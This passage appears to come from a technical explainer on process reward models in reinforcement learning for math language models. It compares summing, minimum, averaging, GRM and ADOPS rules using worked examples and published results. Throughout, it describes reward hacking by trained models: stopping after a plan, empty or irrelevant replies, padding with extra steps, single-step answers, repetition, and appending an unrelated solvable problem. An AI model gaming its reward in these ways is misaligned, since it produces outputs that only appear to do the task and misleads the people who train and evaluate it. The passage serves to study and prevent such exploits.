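A nine-step solution from training shows why. Its first three steps plan the work, and the other six carry it out, several of them wrongly. With summed scores, the first planning step has a return of 2.54, and the six working steps have returns between −1.24 and −0.17. Training therefore makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. The model learned to stop after the plan. In one answer, it listed seven things to do with a trigonometric expression and calculated none of them. Every line of such a plan may be correct, so better correctness labels wouldn't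 remove the incentive. With the minimum instead of the sum, all nine steps have negative returns, and the largest reduction falls on the first wrong step.

PURE trained stably for over 200 steps. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on about 8,000 problems. In the mixed run, only a tenth of the problems had checked answers.

| Training reward | Average, five benchmarks (%) | AMC23 (%) | Average without AMC23 (%) |
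|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Success reward alone | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Process scores alone, minimum | 49.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Process scores, minimum, with some success rewards | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

The mixed run's 5-point lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of competition problems, where it solved nine more than the other two trained models. Without that benchmark, the three are within a point of each other. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate all the figures. The mixed run still beat the success reward alone on two other base models, by 2.7 and 3.8 points. The more useful result may be that it matched full checking with a tenth of the checked answers, and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps.

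Taking the minimum can also be exploited. When trained on process scores alone, the model eventually wrote replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each line using only the text up to that point, so it gives such a line a high score even though no solution follows. In the 7-billion-parameter run, this began at training step 270, when the process reward rose while the success rate fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only process scores, and adding the checked answers prevented it.

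Another exploit came from the baseline. One version of the code subtracted the other responses' average process reward at every step, so a response with more steps lost more reward. The model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step. Dividing the baseline by the maximum response length and applying it to tokens instead of steps solved this.

Checking answers doesn't remove every risk. In a mixed run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards, training collapsed at step 365, five updates after the first long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers appeared. Repeating a correct line doesn't lower the minimum or affect the answer check. When the team gave zero reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, the model repeated itself in different words.

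### Averages and the number of steps

Dividing the sum of the step scores by the number of steps limits the gain from padding but doesn't remove it. The process part is then the mean score, which is 0.83 for solution A, 0.87 for B and 0.55 for C, and the totals are 1.83, 1.87 and 0.55. B, the padded solution, still has a slightly higher total than A because its restatements score above A's mean. Adding any line that scores above the current mean raises the total, although the mean can't exceed 1.

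Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw models exploit averages in both directions. Their PRM is itself a language model that writes a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B without checked answers, so the PRM's final verdict y, 1 or 0, takes the place of R. They compared four rules, all with GRPO and 16 solutions per problem:

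- **Verdict only.** The reward is y.
- **Verdict and step average.** The reward is 0.6y plus 0.4 times the share of steps marked correct.
- **Selective advantage.** Each step gets the solution's GRPO weight only if the verdict on the step agrees with the sign of that weight. Otherwise it gets zero.
- **Global step reward.** Each step earns 1/K or −1/K. The code normalises these rewards over all the steps of all 16 solutions, sums them from each step onward, and adds the result to the verdict's weight in a ratio of 0.2 to 0.8.

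The second rule led to what Rahman and colleagues call step inflation. A problem the model solved in 19 steps at training step 80 took 39 at training step 270, with simple additions spread over several lines. Splitting correct work into more steps raises the reward whenever a solution contains a mistake. A wrong solution with one bad step in four earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30, while Solution C, with one bad step in thirteen, earns 0.37. This rule had the lowest accuracy of the four.

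Selective advantage also led to inflation when it had no penalty for extra steps. The PRM had trouble finding errors in very long solutions and marked few steps wrong. The rule itself doesn't prevent padding either, since the twelve true lines of solution C would get a weight of zero even though its answer is wrong.

The global step reward had the opposite effect, and models put the entire solution into one step. The normalisation can favour a single step because it subtracts the average step reward once for every step. In a group made up of the three pen solutions, the average is 0.105. Before division by the standard deviation, the subtraction leaves a total of 0.58 for solution A's four steps and −0.05 for solution B's ten. Rahman and colleagues instead attribute the effect to dividing the reward by the number of steps, since a single correct step earns 1/1 while each of ten earns only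 1/10. But the ten rewards also add up to 1, so this division alone can't favour a single step. The subtraction also caused the one-step answers in PURE.

Averaged over MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, accuracy was 44.0% with selective advantage, 41.2% with the global step reward and 41.1% with the verdict alone, compared with 38% for training on checked answers. The AIME sets are small, so the order among the rules is uncertain. The verdict alone, which uses no step rewards, could also be exploited. Before Rahman and colleagues enforced a strict answer format, the model appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM gave the combination full reward. Accuracy on the actual problems fell to almost zero.

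Averaging can also be used when training the PRM. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM alongside the language model, using a stronger model's solutions as examples. To reduce reward hacking, it uses a solution's average process reward in the PRM's loss. With the PRM's help, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 33.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.7% for the outcome reward alone. We can't tell from this comparison how much the averaging contributed, because it tests the whole method.

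### Subtracting each solution's own mean

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two general methods to language models, with the explicit aim of leaving the optimal policies unchanged. Both methods assume γ = 1.

The simpler one is a form of generalised reward matching (GRM). It subtracts the solution's own average score from every step:

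p_k − (p_1 + … + p_K)/K

The process rewards of any solution then add up to zero, so the total is exactly R, which is 1 for solutions A and B and 0 for solution C. Padding changes the average but not the sum. As with correct shaping, the total preserves the ranking of all policies.

The other method is action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS). It keeps the summed scores and corrects them just enough for right answers to win. Let S be the sum of a solution's process scores from some prefix onward, and S* the highest such sum that the model has obtained from that prefix, or 0 if that is negative. The rule has two cases:

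1. If the answer is right and S is below S*, raise S to S*.
2. If the answer is wrong and S is above 1 + S* − ε, lower S to that limit. Here ε is a small margin.

With R included, every right answer totals at least 1 + S*, and every wrong one totals at most 1 + S* − ε. For the three pen solutions, S* from the bare question is 8.7, which is solution B's sum. Solution A's sum rises from 3.3 to 8.7, so A and B both total 9.7. Solution C stays at 7.2.

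This protects the best policies but can reverse the order of imperfect ones. A policy that is right 90% of the time and otherwise gives a short wrong answer worth 1.8 averages 0.9 × 9.7 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 8.91. A policy that is right only half the time and otherwise writes solution C with four more lines at 0.6, worth 9.6, averages 9.65. Wrong solutions below the limit also keep their full sums, so a longer wrong answer can still beat a shorter one. On questions that the model rarely solves, most comparisons are between such wrong answers.

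### Ranking stored solutions in the VersaPRM data

Forbes and colleagues tested their rules on the VersaPRM dataset, which has about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. The dataset labels each line of a solution 1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor, and records whether the solution's answer is right. For each question, they computed the total reward of every stored solution and found which had the highest. They counted a wrong solution with the highest total, including ties, as a false positive, and a right solution with a lower total as a false negative.

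| Rule | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) | Right and first (%) | Wrong and not first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed labels | 3.2 | 44.8 | 7.4 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 13.5 | 0.6 | 51.6 | 34.2 |
| GRM and ADOPS (same result) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

With summed labels, about three in ten of the top-ranked solutions had a wrong answer (3.2 out of 10.6). Most correct solutions were false negatives, but many of them presumably ranked below a longer correct solution.

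Delta removed nearly all the false negatives but produced more false positives than plain summing. This is probably less of a problem than it looks, because a large share of the false positives probably comes from questions with no right solution in the dataset, where a wrong one could come first without beating a right one. Delta's total is R plus the first line's label, so if R is 0 or 1, a wrong solution can beat a right one only when the right one has a poor first line. Each right solution beaten this way would be a false negative, and there are only about 500 of those, compared with more than 11,000 false positives.

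The zeros for GRM follow from its formula, because ranking solutions by a total equal to R can't disagree with R. ADOPS likewise places right answers above wrong ones by construction. The test is still evidence that real step labels contain incentives to prefer wrong solutions. But it ranks stored solutions without training a model, so it can't show whether either rule improves accuracy or how a language model would respond to either rule.

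### Rewards that depend on later steps

Training can treat two solutions differently even when their total rewards are equal. Policy gradients usually leave out the rewards from before a step, which is harmless only if the step can't affect them. Under GRM it can, because every new line changes the solution's average and therefore the reward of every earlier line. Forbes and colleagues note that this version drops one of their earlier version's conditions on independence from the future. Their claim that the optimal policies stay the same holds for the total reward, but a gradient based on return-to-go no longer estimates the gradient of that total.

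In the pen example, solutions A and B share their first three lines. Solution A then gives the answer, which scores 1.0. The solution's average score is 0.825, so the answer's return-to-go is 1 + 1.0 − 0.825 = 1.175. Solution B continues with a restatement. Its last seven scores add up to 6.4, and seven times its average of 0.87 is 6.09, so the restatement's return-to-go is 1 + 6.4 − 6.09 = 1.31. The gradient again favours padding, although both solutions have a total reward of 1.

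A developer can avoid this by weighting every step by the whole total. That follows the objective correctly, but the total is R, so the process scores drop out and training is the same as with the success reward alone. GRM can therefore keep its guarantee or use the step scores to assign credit, but not both.

Delta has the same fault, which explains why it can discourage finishing. The reward for step k − 1 contains −p_k, which isn't known until the model writes step k. If the code assigns each part of the reward to the step that determines it, the return-to-go from the second step onward becomes αp_{k−1} + R. The score then acts as a baseline, and the preference for high-scoring steps disappears except at the first step.

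With PURE's minimum, the problem depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and the first three steps score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. A fourth step scored 1.0 gets a process return of 0 because it comes after the worst step. A fourth step scored 0.5 becomes the worst step and gets 0.5, so the gradient favours the worse step. Cheng and colleagues' PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, which prevents this for steps that are clearly wrong. A developer using the minimum with an ordinary probability p should therefore shift the scores first, for instance to 2p − 1.

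Clip and potential-based shaping don't have this fault, because each reward is fixed as soon as the model has written the step. A biased gradient doesn't always ruin training, though. PURE and Delta both trained far better than plain sums, and Setlur and colleagues deliberately accept such a bias to help exploration. But a proof about total reward doesn't cover training with a biased gradient, so a developer has to rely on experiments.

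### Comparing the rules before training

The table gives the totals for the three pen solutions, with R included and α = 1. "Settled at once" means later steps can't change a step's reward.

| Rule | A, concise | B, padded | C, long and wrong | Settled at once | What the total preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4.3 | 9.7 | 7.2 | Yes | Nothing in general | Any extra step with a positive score pays |
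| Potential-based shaping | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Yes | Ranking of all policies | Code that breaks the cancellation |
| Clip, η = 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.9 | Yes | Upper limit of R | Merging or skipping difficult steps |
| Delta | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | No | Limits of R and R + α | High-scoring openings, putting off the answer |
| Clip, then Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | No | Upper limit of R | Openings that score above η |
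| Minimum (T near 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | No | Process part within the range of one score | Empty or irrelevant replies |
| Average | 1.83 | 1.87 | 0.55 | No | Process part within the range of one score | Padding with lines above the average |
| GRM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | No | Ranking of all policies | Padding, if training uses return-to-go |
| ADOPS | 9.7 | 9.7 | 7.2 | No | Optimal policies only | Long wrong answers |

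A developer can test any of these rules before starting reinforcement learning by ranking stored solutions, which takes little compute. The solutions should come from the language model that will be trained, with several for each question and both right and wrong answers among them. The developer scores them with the actual training code and counts how often a wrong solution scores higher than a right one, leaving out questions where every answer is wrong. Counting how often a right solution scores lower than a longer right one also helps, because padding shows up there first.

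Stored solutions won't contain tricks the model hasn't learned yet, so the developer should add some by hand. The developer can draw these from published failures: a solution with twenty restatements, the same solution written as a single step, a plan without any calculation, an empty reply, and a wrong answer followed by a correct solution to an unrelated problem. None of these should have a higher total than the plain correct solution.

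Comparing only the totals would miss the faults in GRM and Delta. To find them, the developer can cut a correct solution just before its last line and continue it in two ways, once with the answer and once with a restatement followed by the answer. The developer then compares the weights that the training code gives to the answer in the first version and the restatement in the second. If the restatement gets the larger weight, the model is likely to learn to pad even though the totals are equal. During training, the developer should log the number of steps and the checked accuracy alongside the process reward. These are worth checking often, because one of Cheng and colleagues' runs went from normal to collapsed within five updates.
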